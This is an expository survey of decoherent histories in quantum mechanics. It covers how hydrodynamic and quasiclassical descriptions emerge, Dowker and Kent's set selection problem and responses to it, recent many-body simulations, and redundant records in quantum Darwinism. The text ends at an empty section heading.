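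*Decoherent Histories and the Emergent Classicality of Local Densities* (Halliwell, 1999) estimates how large is large enough. It starts from a superposition of two orthogonal states, |a⟩ and |b⟩, in each of which every cell has a nearly definite number of particles. If each state still has nearly definite numbers after evolving, a projector onto a range much wider than the remaining uncertainty either leaves the state alone or deletes it. The interference between the two histories is therefore the overlap of the evolved states, which evolution keeps at zero. This holds even if the two states later come to have the same densities.

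The argument works only if the numbers stay nearly definite. For N independent particles, the squared relative fluctuation in a cell is of order 1/N. Collisions correlate particles within some distance L of one another, so a cell of volume V then behaves like V/L³ independent regions, and the squared relative fluctuation becomes roughly L³/V. A cell ten correlation lengths across has fluctuations of about 3 per cent, and one a thousand lengths across about 0.003 per cent. The estimate assumes, as in kinetic theory, that three-particle correlations are negligible and that particles further apart than L are independent. Halliwell's *Decoherence of Histories and Hydrodynamic Equations for a Linear Oscillator Chain* finds approximate decoherence, again for sufficiently large cells, in an explicitly solvable model of particles joined by springs.

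In 2007 Gell-Mann and Hartle called this the best result available but saw a weakness in it. When the fluctuations are this small, each starting state has essentially only one history with an appreciable probability, so there is little to interfere. They suspected that the cells were much coarser than they needed to be. Halliwell (2009) accepts a related limit in *Macroscopic Superpositions, Decoherent Histories and the Emergence of Hydrodynamic Behaviour*. A fluid may follow its classical path, make one large and improbable departure from it, and return. Physicists can test the probability of this, but near-conservation only shows that it is approximately zero. Specifying such a history takes more information than the densities at one time contain, and he concludes that an environment has to store that information.

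These arguments infer decoherence from the behaviour of states and projectors, without computing D. Strasberg, Reinhard and Schindler (2023), in *Everything Everywhere All At Once*, computed it exactly for a small model with no separate environment, starting from a single state vector. Two weakly coupled bodies exchange energy, and the coarse-graining distinguishes only three cases: one body has more, the other has more, or they have about the same. For histories of two to five steps, the average interference fell roughly as one over the square root of the dimension of the Hilbert space, which they varied from 5 to 50,000. The worst-case interference fell a little more slowly. Since the dimension grows exponentially with the number of particles, interference in anything visible to the naked eye would be extremely small if the trend continues. The model tests decoherence but not hydrodynamics,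 because its interaction is a random matrix and its histories are chance jumps among three macrostates.

Strasberg and colleagues attribute much of the effect to chaotic dynamics, which Gell-Mann and Hartle do not mention among their conditions. *Decoherence of Histories* (2024) supports them with exact calculations on a chain of interacting spins, in which chaos made decoherence markedly stronger. But chaos isn't always necessary, since *Emergence of non-Markovian Decoherent Histories in Integrable Environment* (2025) obtains decoherent histories for a small system whose surroundings are not chaotic. Near-conservation isn't necessary either. *Decoherent Histories from Local Spectral Dephasing in Quantum Many-Body Systems* (2026) describes local quantities whose histories decohere because the quantities quickly lose all memory of their initial values. Such histories have valid probabilities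 but are useless for prediction, so the argument for conserved quantities must include predictability as well as decoherence.

### Closed equations

The conservation laws imply that a cell's contents change only through flows across its walls. This gives five equations, one for energy, one for particle number and three for the momentum components. But the flows are also unknown. In a gas of non-interacting particles on a line, for example, the flow of energy depends on the average cube of the velocity. If half the particles move right at speed 1 and half move left at speed 1, the average velocity is 0, the average square is 1 and the average cube is 0, so no net energy flows. If a fifth of them move right at speed 2 and the rest move left at speed ½, the average velocity and the average square are unchanged, but the average cube is 1.5 and energy flows to the right. The two gases have the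 same particle number, momentum and energy, so no equation in those variables alone can predict how either will evolve.

Collisions remove the ambiguity by bringing each cell to local equilibrium. This usually happens long before the whole fluid evens out, because conserved quantities can only even out by moving from cell to cell. In the gas on a line, the velocities in a cell then follow a bell curve, and its mean and width determine the average cube. The general form is an effective density matrix,

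ρ̃ = Z⁻¹ exp[−Σ β(E − u·P − μN)],

where the sum runs over cells, E, P and N are a cell's energy, momentum and particle number, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The inverse temperature β, the velocity u and the chemical potential μ (which governs the density) make five numbers per cell, and the five expected values determine them. They in turn determine the flows, so the equations close. If conditions vary only gradually from cell to cell, the result is the Navier–Stokes equation, with a pressure and viscosity that depend on the local equilibrium. The temperature in it comes from the spread of momentum inside a cell and requires no outside heat bath.

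This standard derivation concerns average values, but Hartle (2008), in *The quasiclassical realms of this quantum universe*, insists that averages are not enough. The Moon, for example, moves classically if the histories that obey Newton's laws have nearly all the probability. Halliwell points out that decoherence helps here because it allows each part of an initial superposition to be treated separately. Each part settles into its own local equilibrium and follows its own hydrodynamic equations, so the matter might be a gas in one part and a liquid in another. He verified the approach to local equilibrium in the oscillator chain and considers it highly plausible for other systems. One also has to follow all three densities together, since momentum density alone does not usually obey a closed equation even in classical physics.

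### Noise and inertia

The interactions that produce decoherence also disturb the variables they decohere, and this is why predictability needs more coarse-graining. Hartle shows the conflict in a model of one oscillator of mass M coupled to a warm bath of others. A history specifies the oscillator's position at regular intervals, to within a distance Δ. The histories decohere if the intervals are longer than roughly

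t = ħ²/(2MγkTΔ²),

where T is the temperature of the bath, k is Boltzmann's constant and γ measures the strength of the coupling. The probability of a particular path contains the factor

exp[−(M/8γkT) ∫ E(t)² dt],

where E(t) is now the amount by which the path departs from the classical equation of motion, including friction. The larger M/8γkT is, the more closely likely paths follow the classical one.

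Doubling the temperature halves the decoherence time, but it also halves M/8γkT, so typical departures from the classical path grow by a factor of √2. Stronger coupling has the same two effects. Only increasing the mass improves both decoherence and predictability, which in practice means following larger lumps of matter. Hartle concludes that classical prediction requires far more coarse-graining than the uncertainty principle alone would suggest.

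For a fluid, the cells must therefore be large enough to decohere and larger still to withstand the noise, but small enough to reach local equilibrium faster than their contents change.

### The entropy of the description

At any one moment, a quasiclassical description leaves out nearly everything about the exact state, and Gell-Mann and Hartle define its entropy as the amount of missing information. They take the expected energy, momentum and particle number of every cell and consider all the density matrices that agree with them. The entropy of the description is the largest von Neumann entropy among those matrices:

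S = max[−Tr(ρ̃ ln ρ̃)], with the expected cell values held fixed.

Even if the universe has a single state vector, whose von Neumann entropy is zero, S will still be enormous. The matrix that maximizes the entropy is the local equilibrium matrix that closes the equations of motion, so the same coarse-graining gives both the fluid's laws and its entropy. If one fixes only the totals for the whole box, this matrix becomes the ordinary equilibrium matrix and S becomes the textbook thermodynamic entropy, S = β(⟨H⟩ − F), where ⟨H⟩ is the expected energy and F is the free energy.

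S depends on how the system is divided into cells. For example, suppose two cells contain a hundred atoms each, and every atom is either in its ground state or in one excited state. An expected 10 atoms are excited in the first cell and 50 in the second. With both expected energies fixed, the maximum entropy is 32.5 + 69.3 = 101.8. With only the total of 60 excited atoms fixed, it is 122.2. Merging cells can never lower S, since it removes constraints. If energy now flows until 30 atoms are excited in each cell, the two-cell entropy rises from 101.8 to 122.2, consistent with the second law, while the one-cell entropy stays at 122.2.

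S uses expected values at one time, whereas histories use ranges at many times. Gell-Mann and Hartle chose expected values because the first law of thermodynamics relates changes in expected energy to changes in entropy. But if one applies the formula to the state of the whole universe, and Goldstein and colleagues' heater is on in one branch and off in another, S describes the room in neither branch. One therefore has to apply the formula to one branch at a time.

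S can keep rising only if it starts low and equilibrium is far away. Near-conservation keeps equilibrium far away because the cells exchange their contents slowly. The low start has to come from the initial state of the universe. Early matter was close to thermal equilibrium but spread almost evenly through space, and gravity can increase entropy a great deal by clumping it. Gell-Mann and Hartle specify that the initial entropy was low "for the coarse graining in question", which is compatible with Rovelli's point that entropy might increase in another direction for other variables.

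### What is left to choose

A quasiclassical coarse-graining requires choosing times, cells and ranges. Small changes in the ranges give a slightly different realm with the same laws, so Hartle prefers to speak of quasiclassical realms in the plural. Cell size matters much more, since it affects both the entropy and how informative the histories are. Hartle's rule is to make the cells as small as decoherence and predictability allow. He argues that the coarse-graining of a maximally refined realm is a feature of the universe rather than somebody's choice.

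The finest workable grain varies from place to place and from branch to branch. In the gas cloud that became the solar system, large cells and long time intervals were suitable at first. Where the Earth later condensed, smaller cells and shorter intervals became workable, because the higher density caused more collisions, and so faster decoherence, and fitted the same inertia into a smaller volume. In other branches the Earth formed somewhere else or not at all, so no fixed grid can be the finest workable one in every branch. Gell-Mann and Hartle therefore let the cells, ranges and times at each step depend on what has already happened in that branch.

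Nobody has carried out this refinement for a realistic universe, and Hartle lists it among the open problems. It is also unclear what to optimise. *A Measure of Classicality* (Hartle and Gell-Mann, 2021) proposes minimising the sum of three quantities: the length of the shortest computer program that describes the set of histories with their probabilities, the entropy of those probabilities, and the average logarithm of the number of fine-grained histories in each class. Minimising this sum favours simple variables, nearly deterministic behaviour and fine detail. However, Hartle and Gell-Mann found that a set whose only alternatives are whether or not the system is still in its own state |Ψ⟩ scores almost perfectly, although it contains no classical physics. They suggest admitting only sets that meet a further condition, perhaps one based on locality, but they do not formulate it. Until somebody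 does, the claim that the universe fixes the grain is physically well motivated but not established.

### The universe and its observers

Gell-Mann and Hartle hold that the maximally refined realms exist whether or not anyone uses them. These realms result from the Hamiltonian, the initial quantum state and the long series of chance events since. In his 1993 talk *Quasiclassical Realms In A Quantum Universe*, Hartle points out that almost any state has some quasiclassical realm, because one can begin with the total energy in a box and subdivide the box until decoherence starts to fail. Reproducing our particular realm is much harder, because a state's histories must have the same mutual interference and the same probabilities as ours, which amounts to one equation for every pair of histories. Solutions should exist only if the square of the number of histories is no greater than the dimension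 of the Hilbert space. As the realm becomes more refined, the states that reproduce it become a tiny fraction of the total.

Observers are physical systems inside a realm. Gell-Mann and Hartle call them information gathering and utilizing systems, or IGUSes, which include people and anything else that collects information and acts on it. An IGUS uses a description far coarser than the most refined realm and follows only the parts of its surroundings that matter to it, such as food and predators. The size of the cells in this description and the choice of what to follow depend on the IGUS, but on this account the regularities it exploits do not.

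Hartle adds that people can only ask why they use quasiclassical variables from inside a quasiclassical realm, since they are themselves described by such variables. He leaves open whether creatures elsewhere in the same realm might have senses that register quite different quantities. Answering that would require the probabilities of alternative evolutionary histories, and according to Hartle nobody can yet even state that calculation precisely.

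## Whether the quasiclassical realm is unique

Gell-Mann and Hartle's explanation of why creatures like us use quasiclassical variables assumes a quasiclassical realm. But quantum mechanics gives equally consistent probabilities to an enormous number of other realms, most of which look nothing like the familiar world. The set selection problem is to say which realm describes what happens, and why. If the laws and the initial state alone determined the realm, macrostates would be independent of observers in the strongest sense, because the choice of realm would not depend on who was describing the world.

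### One qubit with two pasts

A qubit starts in |+⟩ at noon and does not evolve. At three o'clock, a measurement in the {|0⟩, |1⟩} basis gives 0. What was its state between noon and three?

One set of histories specifies whether the qubit is 0 or 1 at one o'clock and again at three. Only two of these histories have nonzero branch vectors, |0⟩/√2 and |1⟩/√2. These vectors are orthogonal, so the set decoheres. Given that the qubit is 0 at three, it was 0 at one o'clock with probability 1.

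The histories that specify + or − at two o'clock and 0 or 1 at three have the same nonzero branch vectors as before, and this set decoheres too. Given the final 0, the qubit was still + at two o'clock with probability 1.

A set that contains all three questions does not decohere, because the four histories that end in 0 have branch vectors ±|0⟩/(2√2), which are all multiples of one another. Each has squared length 1/8, so summing over the alternatives at one o'clock gives "+ at two, then 0" a probability of ¼, but the set without the one o'clock question gives it ½. Coarse-graining a decoherent set always leaves it decoherent, so no refinement of the combined set decoheres either. The two descriptions therefore have no common decoherent refinement.

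Dowker and Kent discuss a measured spin of this kind, which they credit to Griffiths, in *On the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics*. Kent (1998) points out in *Quantum Histories* that different sets can even give contrary answers to questions about the same moment. Suppose a particle in one of three boxes starts in (|A⟩ + |B⟩ + |C⟩)/√3, and a later measurement finds it in (|A⟩ + |B⟩ − |C⟩)/√3. If the histories specify only whether the particle was in A in the meantime, the alternative "not in A" has amplitude 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the particle was certainly in A. The same calculation for B shows that it was certainly in B, and gives probability zero to "in A or C", a region that contains A.

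Kent proposes a stricter condition, ordered consistency, to exclude such cases. It requires a less specific version of a history to be at least as probable as the original, even when the two belong to different sets. The histories in the example violate this condition, because "in A, then found" has probability 1/9 while the less specific "in A or C, then found" has probability 0. Kent argues that nobody has convincingly shown that all of ordinary physics satisfies the condition, and that it is far too weak to solve the selection problem in any case.

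### Dowker and Kent's argument

Gell-Mann and Hartle start from the premise that all decoherent sets have the same standing in the theory. The definition of decoherence does not refer to tables, planets or fluids, and they do not claim that it favours quasiclassical sets.

The next premise is that alternatives are not merely numerous but form continuous families. Suppose the universe has a single initial state vector and a decoherent set has fewer branches than the Hilbert space has dimensions. Take one branch, with normalized vector |h⟩, and any vector |e⟩ of length one that is orthogonal to all the branches. For any two complex numbers with |z₁|² + |z₂|² = 1, define

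|φ₊⟩ = z₁|h⟩ + z₂*|e⟩ and |φ₋⟩ = z₂|h⟩ − z₁*|e⟩.

We can end the histories by asking whether the universe is in |φ₊⟩, in |φ₋⟩ or in neither. The answer is "neither" on every branch except the chosen one, so the other branches don't change. The chosen branch splits into two orthogonal pieces. The extended set therefore decoheres for any z₁ and z₂.

The state |e⟩ need not resemble |h⟩. If |h⟩ has the Moon in its expected place and |e⟩ has it a thousand kilometres away, then for z₁ = z₂ = 1/√2 both possible outcomes are superpositions of the Moon in two places. The history is classical up to that moment but not afterwards. Dowker and Kent conclude that most continuations are non-classical in this way.

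Dowker and Kent prove, under the same assumptions, that no ordinary prediction belongs to every continuation, so the choice between continuations matters. For example, "the Moon is in its expected place" is true in |h⟩ and false in |e⟩, so it is related to the superposition question as 0/1 is to +/−. Once the histories include the superposition question, adding the Moon question makes them interfere. The only exception is a set of histories that has used up all the dimensions, in which case nothing further can happen by chance.

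Slightly more can be said about the past. Omnès proposed calling a statement true if it can be added, with probability 1, to every decoherent set that contains the known facts. He thought that statements about measurement results and the positions of unobserved objects met this criterion. Dowker and Kent show that neither kind does in general, and Omnès accepted the correction. If someone saw a tree in a forest yesterday and sees it there again today, it is true in Omnès's sense that the tree stood there overnight, but not that it stood there last year or will stand there tomorrow.

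One also cannot infer from one object being quasiclassical in a set of histories that another is. Suppose a single coin toss has set two qubits both to 0 or both to 1. Consider histories that first specify whether the pair is in |0⟩|+⟩, and after that follow only whether the first qubit is 0. These histories decohere, but adding the later question of whether both qubits are 0 would destroy the decoherence, because the |0⟩|+⟩ and |0⟩|−⟩ pieces both contribute to that answer and interfere. The set therefore follows the first qubit but cannot include the fact that the second matches it. Dowker and Kent suggest that, similarly, there are sets in which, at least for short times, the Earth is quasiclassical and the Moon is not, and which cannot be refined to make the Moon quasiclassical too.

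The last premise is that observations do not identify the right set, because all the continuations share the observations made so far. Kent compares this with general relativity, which also has many solutions and doesn't determine which one describes our universe. In general relativity, physicists can work out the local solution by measuring conditions in one region, but in the histories formalism, data from any finite stretch of time leave the set almost completely open. The formalism supports conditional predictions, such as "if the quasiclassical set is the relevant one, the Moon will rise", but not the unconditional prediction that it will.

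The mathematics holds for exactly decoherent sets and a pure initial state, including in infinite dimensions. For mixed initial states, Dowker and Kent rely on comparing the number of free parameters with the number of equations, and they extrapolate from very small systems because larger ones are intractable. That extrapolation seems safe enough. People have instead disputed whether a physical theory must provide more than conditional predictions.

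### Keeping all the sets

Griffiths calls a decoherent set a framework. He accepts that there are many frameworks and forbids combining them. If one framework implies that the qubit was 0 at one o'clock and another that it was + at two, each conclusion is correct in its own framework, but "0 at one and + at two" is meaningless. He compares this with the loss of absolute time in special relativity. The two frameworks are different ways of describing a system, and no contradiction arises unless they are combined.

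Some such rule is unavoidable. Dowker and Kent give an example with three yes-or-no questions about a qubit prepared as 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. Any two of the questions form a decoherent set. The answers to questions 1 and 2 differ 10 per cent of the time, those to 2 and 3 differ 2 per cent, and those to 1 and 3 differ 20 per cent. If all three answers existed together, 1 and 3 could differ only when 1 differed from 2 or 2 differed from 3, which happens at most 12 per cent of the time. A joint distribution would need a probability of −1/25 somewhere, so the frameworks cannot all be partial views of a single list of facts with ordinary probabilities.

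But the rule does not determine which framework to use. As Dowker and Kent put it, the rule allows Griffiths to predict that the universe will stay quasiclassical and also to predict that it will not, provided he never makes both predictions at once. They report that Griffiths partly concedes the point, in that he thinks unconditional predictions need a theory of human experience in addition to the formalism.

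Gell-Mann and Hartle concede something similar but are less troubled by it. In *Equivalent Sets of Histories and Multiple Quasiclassical Realms*, they allow that there may be several inequivalent quasiclassical realms, with creatures evolving in more than one, and perhaps still more deterministic realms of another kind. One candidate is Seth Lloyd's description of the universe as a quantum computer. They use their evolutionary argument to explain why people experience a quasiclassical world.

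Dowker and Kent's objection to this is the most damaging part of their paper. A person alive at noon appears in the quasiclassical set and equally in every set that agrees with it until noon and then stops being quasiclassical. If experience follows all these sets, nobody has reason to expect a classical afternoon. If it follows only the sets in which the brain continues to behave classically, a quasiclassical future is guaranteed, but by an assumption about experience. They call the assumption plausible, and necessary if the formalism is to describe our experience at all. But evolution does not imply it, because the evolutionary account itself describes events within one of the sets. One could build the assumption into the theory by letting each creature's own variables define the set that is real for it, but the theory would then contain no correlation between one creature's experience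 and another's, which is solipsism.

Dowker and Kent are also unconvinced that creatures adapted to two different realms could find out about each other through variables the realms have in common. If each pair among three creatures shares a decoherent set, every pair has a joint probability distribution, but there could still be none for all three, as with the three questions about the qubit. Gell-Mann and Hartle later replaced "communicate" with "infer", but Dowker and Kent say the difficulty remains.

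### Attempts to shorten the list

Some of the rival realms are duplicates. A closed quantum theory consists of a Hamiltonian, an initial state and a set of histories, and Gell-Mann and Hartle show that transforming all three by one fixed unitary operator, in effect a rotation of Hilbert space, gives the same physics under different labels. In a laboratory, different operators describe different measurements because each goes with a different apparatus outside the system, but in a closed system the apparatus is rotated along with everything else.

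The two pasts of the qubit are not duplicates in this sense. The questions at one and three o'clock are the same in one set and incompatible in the other, and no rotation turns commuting operators into non-commuting ones. Dowker and Kent used an even looser equivalence, which ignores the Hamiltonian and keeps only the order of the times. They doubted that their conclusions would change in practice even if one treated all sets with the same nonzero probabilities as identical.

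A more ambitious approach requires more than decoherence. *Strong Decoherence* gives an early version of Gell-Mann and Hartle's condition that lasting records must protect past alternatives. Here, later questions may come only from operators that leave the existing records alone.

Requiring that existing records be respected does not determine which question comes next. Take two qubits in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, where the second qubit records whether the first is 0 or 1. The permitted operators include every operator on the first qubit. Asking next whether the first qubit is 0 or 1 repeats the old answer, while asking whether it is + or − gives a new random result, and both questions respect the record. Dowker and Kent's continuations also respect the record if the record subspaces are chosen large enough to contain both |h⟩ and |e⟩.

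Kent objects that the condition, as published, restricts nothing, since every set that satisfies medium decoherence also satisfies it. He does not explain why. One gap in the definition is that it lets an unspecified unitary operator adjust the permitted questions from one time to the next. Gell-Mann and Hartle published another version of strong decoherence in 2013, after this criticism, but it too is a condition on how the past is preserved, so it still leaves a choice of which questions to ask next.

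The remaining hope is a numerical measure of classicality that scores the familiar realm far above its competitors. Dowker and Kent point out that decoherent sets come in continuous families, so the highest-scoring set under any reasonable measure will have neighbours that score almost as well. For the measure to succeed, these neighbours would all have to describe similar worlds. Such a measure could in principle deal with the strange continuations, since it scores entire histories and would presumably give a lower score to a set that turned bizarre partway through. But finding one is difficult, and Hartle and Gell-Mann's own candidate gives an almost perfect score to a set in which nothing happens.

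It is also unclear what a successful measure would be for. Gell-Mann and Hartle want it to identify and describe quasiclassical realms within quantum mechanics. Dowker and Kent think physics needs an additional law, so to answer them the measure would have to come with the law that the highest-scoring set is the one realized in nature. Kent shows that at least one law that selects a set exists if one gives up decoherence. In the collapse model of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, each particle's wavefunction contracts to a width of about 10⁻⁵ centimetres at random moments, on average once in 10¹⁵ seconds. In a speck of 10²⁰ particles, a contraction therefore occurs on average every hundred-thousandth of a second. Kent reads the contractions as events in a history, and the model as a rule that picks the set of histories at random. These histories interfere slightly, so the model disagrees with standard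 quantum mechanics and experiments could refute it.

### Patterns without sharp edges

Everett's followers instead deny that a theory must supply an exact set. The philosopher David Wallace defends this position at length in *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012). He argues that higher-level things such as tigers are patterns in the underlying physics, and that we count them as real because theories that mention them explain and predict much that we could not otherwise handle. Zoology does not need a law of particle physics specifying exactly which molecules belong to a tiger. On his view, branches of the wavefunction are patterns in the same sense, and approximate decoherence is enough to give them stable, independent behaviour.

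In return, Wallace has to give up any exact answer to when a branching occurs or how many branches there are. His criterion rules out the continuations in which the Moon dissolves into a superposition, because no simple laws hold between one such question and the next and there is no pattern to study. But it does not rule out a second, quite different family of patterns that is equally rich, and it would count any such family as real too. The view also makes explanatory value part of what it takes to be a branch, so whether branches are observer-independent depends on whether explanatory value is.

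Dowker and Kent could accept that ordinary descriptions are approximate without changing their position. They argue that a typical approximately decoherent set of a few coarse histories lies close to an exactly decoherent one, since there are far more adjustable parameters than conditions to satisfy. On their account, one can therefore keep a precise theory and use approximations in practice. The argument fails for very detailed sets, because in a space of n dimensions one can construct approximately decoherent sets with more than n histories, and no exactly decoherent set has that many.

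### Two bodies exchanging heat

Strasberg and colleagues reverse this preference and treat approximation as the solution. They argue that slow and coarse observables of large systems have no set selection problem. Their evidence is a simulation of two bodies exchanging heat, in which average interference fell roughly as 1/√D, where D is the Hilbert space dimension. If each particle multiplies D by ten, the average for forty particles is about 10⁻²⁰.

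They held the total energy fixed, drew the starting state at random, and spaced the questions by roughly the time the bodies take to relax. At each size they ran nine combinations of random interaction and starting state, and the results were close together. They measured average interference and, as a worst case, how well an experimenter who picked the most revealing times could tell the true probabilities from those of a classical random process. They then tested whether the pattern held with less typical starting states and with a coupling ten times as strong. The table gives the exponent α in D^(−α), so larger values mean faster decoherence.

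| Case | Average interference | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Weak coupling, random starting state | about 0.5 | about 0.4 |
| Weak coupling, starting state of definite energy | about 0.44 | about 0.2 |
| Strong coupling, three or more steps | about 0.15 | about 0 at five steps |

With strong coupling, each body's energy is no longer a slow variable. It is then unclear whether interference is suppressed at all for long histories, even though the coarse-graining is just as coarse. This is good evidence that slowness matters.

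Robustness connects these results to the selection problem. In the simulations, the energy histories decohered for nearly any starting state, for various time spacings and for projectors rotated in several ways. By contrast, the set that only distinguishes whether the universe is still in its own state |Ψ(t)⟩ decoheres exactly, but decoherence soon fails if one keeps the projector and changes the initial state. Strasberg and colleagues conjecture that the great majority of decoherent sets are fragile like this, and that the robust ones form an island of similar, nearly compatible descriptions. They don't want the island to contain only one description, because two people who read a dial from slightly different angles use slightly different observables and still have to agree.

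Requiring robustness partly answers Dowker and Kent, because their strange continuations use projectors built from the exact branch vector |h⟩, which a slightly different initial state would in general spoil. But robustness is not enough to single out the quasiclassical realm. Suppose the energy levels of an isolated body are numbered in order, and its states are sorted by whether the number is odd or even. This coarse-graining has two classes, the body never moves from one to the other, and the histories decohere exactly for every initial state and every choice of times. Yet no creature will ever use this variable, because reading it would require distinguishing energy levels that are exponentially close together in a large body.

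Strasberg and colleagues do exclude such cases, by limiting the conjecture to histories that are locally and practically accessible. This restriction accounts for much of the selection. "Practically accessible" refers to observers and their instruments, and "local" is a condition that Hartle and Gell-Mann turned to when their measure of classicality failed, but did not formulate. Robustness does not single out slow variables either, since local quantities that quickly stop depending on their past also have decoherent histories.

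The simulation tests only one coarse-graining of one kind of model, plus small variations on it. The paper acknowledges that its argument is not rigorous and does not address the problem for anyone who insists on exact decoherence. Its strongest point is that nobody has presented an interesting rival that is equally stable. This is a fair challenge, but it shifts the burden of proof and does not show that no rival exists.

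### Spins with an internal environment

Strasberg's model has no classical motion to recover. In *Emergent classicality and wavefunction branching in an isolated quantum many-body system*, Pilatowsky-Cameo, Cotler and colleagues (2026) instead simulate an isolated system whose classical counterpart is chaotic.

The system consists of N qubits, pictured as small spins. Its macroscopic variable is their sum, the collective spin, which behaves like an arrow whose tip moves on a sphere. The basic motion, called a kicked top, twists the arrow by an amount that depends on its direction and then turns it through a fixed angle at regular intervals. Most spins start pointing the same way, but a few, k in number, are paired into singlets, in which the two spins cancel. No measurement of the collective spin can detect where the singlets are, so their arrangement can act as an environment even though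 it belongs to the same particles.

For states of a given total spin, the Hilbert space divides exactly into a collective factor and a factor for the arrangements, which Pilatowsky-Cameo and colleagues call the permutation sector. With N = 100 and k = 4, the collective factor has 97 dimensions and the permutation sector has 4,850. The kicked top alone never couples the two, so they add weak disorder of strength ε, made up of random couplings between all pairs of spins, multiplied by the components of the collective spin. The disorder scrambles the arrangement in a way that depends on where the arrow has been.

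In the simulations, once ε exceeds about 1/√N, the collective spin loses coherence as if it were in contact with an outside environment that has no memory. A Lindblad equation describes this with an error that falls as 1/√N. The decoherence rate γ is roughly ε divided by the total spin S, apart from a slowly growing factor.

Classical behaviour takes a little more disorder than the Lindblad equation needs to hold. One theorem shows that a collective spin obeying this equation stays in a mixture of coherent states, the quantum states closest to a definite direction, if γ is at least about 1/S. With γ near ε/S, that would require disorder that does not shrink as the system grows. A sharper theorem, which also admits slightly squeezed states, lowers the threshold to about S^(−4/3), so ε only has to exceed roughly N^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, that is 0.01 for a million spins, compared with 0.001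 for the Lindblad equation to hold. Both theorems start from the Lindblad equation, which is derived heuristically and confirmed numerically, so the step from the exact dynamics to that equation is not proved.

The effect is clear in a run with 200 spins. Without disorder, the quantum distribution over directions develops negative values, which a classical probability cannot have. With ε = 0.06, the negative regions vanish and the distribution matches that of a classical chaotic top with a little noise. The match lasts beyond the Ehrenfest time, at which an isolated chaotic quantum system normally departs from its classical counterpart. The Ehrenfest time grows only as the logarithm of N, so without some form of decoherence even large chaotic systems would soon stop looking classical.

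Because the system is closed, the authors can also inspect the records directly. They describe a history as a sequence of directions and calculate the state |R⟩ that it leaves in the permutation sector. For two histories, the overlap of the records is about

|⟨R′|R⟩|² ≈ exp(−Γd²),

where d² adds up the squared distances between the two paths at successive times. The coefficient is Γ = γS²Δt/(1 + γSΔt), with Δt the interval between questions. Paths that stay apart longer, or lie further apart, therefore leave records that are exponentially easier to tell apart. With no disorder the overlap is 1 for every pair of histories, and they interfere freely. Simulations with 100 spins and five successive branchings agree with the formula.

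The model resolves an old worry about isolated systems by showing that classical motion can emerge without anyone dividing the particles into two groups, since the split here comes from the symmetry between the spins. But the split also depends on the authors' decision, made before the simulation began, to study the collective spin. They also chose disorder that conserves total spin, which keeps the split exact and the computation manageable, and every spin interacts with every other. In ordinary matter, where forces are short-range, they expect the classical variables to be densities averaged over regions of space, and whether the same mechanism works for those is still open.

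Dowker and Kent's construction also applies to this system. With 100 spins, the relevant space has 97 × 4,850 = 470,450 dimensions, and the initial state is pure. Any exactly decoherent set with fewer than 470,450 branches therefore has a continuous family of extensions in which the arrow stops having a direction. This includes a set close to the histories of the arrow.

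## Redundant records and quantum Darwinism

A single hidden record is enough for decoherence, as the undetectable arrangement of the singlets in the kicked-top simulation shows. Facts about everyday objects are easier to access. When a coin lands on a table, trillions of photons scatter off it, and thousands of cameras could each photograph it with a tiny share of the light. Quantum Darwinism concerns how many such records exist and how much of the environment someone must capture to read one.

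Decoherence calculations usually trace out the environment, treating it only as a sink for information. Ollivier and colleagues treat it as a communication channel through which observers can learn about a quantum system without measuring it directly. A direct measurement can change what the next observer finds. For example, after a +/− measurement on a qubit in |0⟩, a 0/1 measurement is equally likely to give either result. Measurements on separate parts of the environment cannot disturb one another in this way, because operators that act on different parts always commute.

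Blume-Kohout and Zurek, in *Quantum Darwinism*, set out rules for counting the records. Observers may not interact directly with the system, since at most one of them could do so without spoiling the others' information. Each observer gets a random collection of environment parts, so they cannot agree in advance on how best to divide them. The count depends on what observers could find out, so no actual observers are needed. The division of the environment into parts must be fixed, because if one could redraw the parts at will, every state in which the system is entangled with its environment would count as perfectly redundant.

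### Partial information plots

The basic quantity is the mutual information between the system S and a fragment F,

I(S:F) = H(S) + H(F) − H(SF).

Here H(S) is the entropy of the decohered system, which is the most that anyone can learn about its pointer state. A partial information plot shows I(S:F), averaged over many fragments of each size, against the number of parts in the fragment. The values below are in bits, where one bit is ln 2 nats.

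If the system and environment together have a single state vector, the plot has a symmetry. The two halves of any division of such a whole have equal entropies. So if F′ is the rest of the environment, H(SF) = H(F′) and H(SF′) = H(F). Adding the two mutual informations gives

I(S:F) + I(S:F′) = 2H(S).

The curve therefore climbs from 0 to 2H(S), and its left half determines its right half. It can climb steadily, which means that every part of the environment adds new information. It can also rise steeply to H(S), stay level until the fragment includes nearly the whole environment, and then rise again. The level stretch, called the plateau, indicates redundancy, because the extra parts only repeat information already in a small fragment. Or the curve can stay near zero until the fragment includes almost half the environment and then jump to nearly 2H(S).

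The clearest plateau belongs to the GHZ state, named after Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger:

(|0⟩|00…0⟩ + |1⟩|11…1⟩)/√2.

Any fragment smaller than the whole environment is in an even mixture of all 0s and all 1s, so H(F) is one bit. The system and fragment together are also in an even mixture of all 0s and all 1s, so H(SF) is one bit and I(S:F) = 1 = H(S). A single environment qubit therefore gives as much information about the system as all but one of them together. For the whole environment, H(SF) falls to zero and the mutual information rises to 2H(S). The extra bit concerns the relative phase, and reading it would take a joint measurement on the system and every environment qubit.

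A state vector chosen at random, with all directions in Hilbert space equally likely, has no plateau. Blume-Kohout and Zurek compute its average entropies from a formula that Don Page conjectured and others later proved. With one system qubit and 16 environment qubits, a fragment of four carries about 0.004 bits of information about the system. The environment holds the information only in correlations among many qubits. Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak (2012), in *The rise and fall of redundancy in decoherence and quantum Darwinism*, compare this to a pair of playing cards, where looking at one card reveals nothing about whether the two have the same suit.

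Random states make up nearly all of Hilbert space and lack redundant records, so the redundancy we observe means that the universe is in a very unusual state. Blume-Kohout and Zurek did not find this surprising, since the universe is not in thermal equilibrium. Redundancy depends on a special initial state, much as the growth of entropy does.

Measuring redundancy requires a tolerance δ, the fraction of H(S) that a fragment may lack and still count as a record. If m is the smallest fragment size whose average information reaches (1 − δ)H(S), and the environment has N parts, then R = N/m. A random state has an R of about 2, because a fragment must contain half the environment to reach this threshold, so a value of 2 means no redundancy. Blume-Kohout and Zurek use a more cautious count. They find the number of separate fragments that meet the tolerance, multiply it by 1 − δ to avoid counting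 partial records as complete ones, and subtract one in case a fragment's information is purely quantum. The choice of δ matters little when R is large. In their simulations, changing δ from 2 to 25 per cent changed R by less than a factor of two.

### A thousand environment qubits

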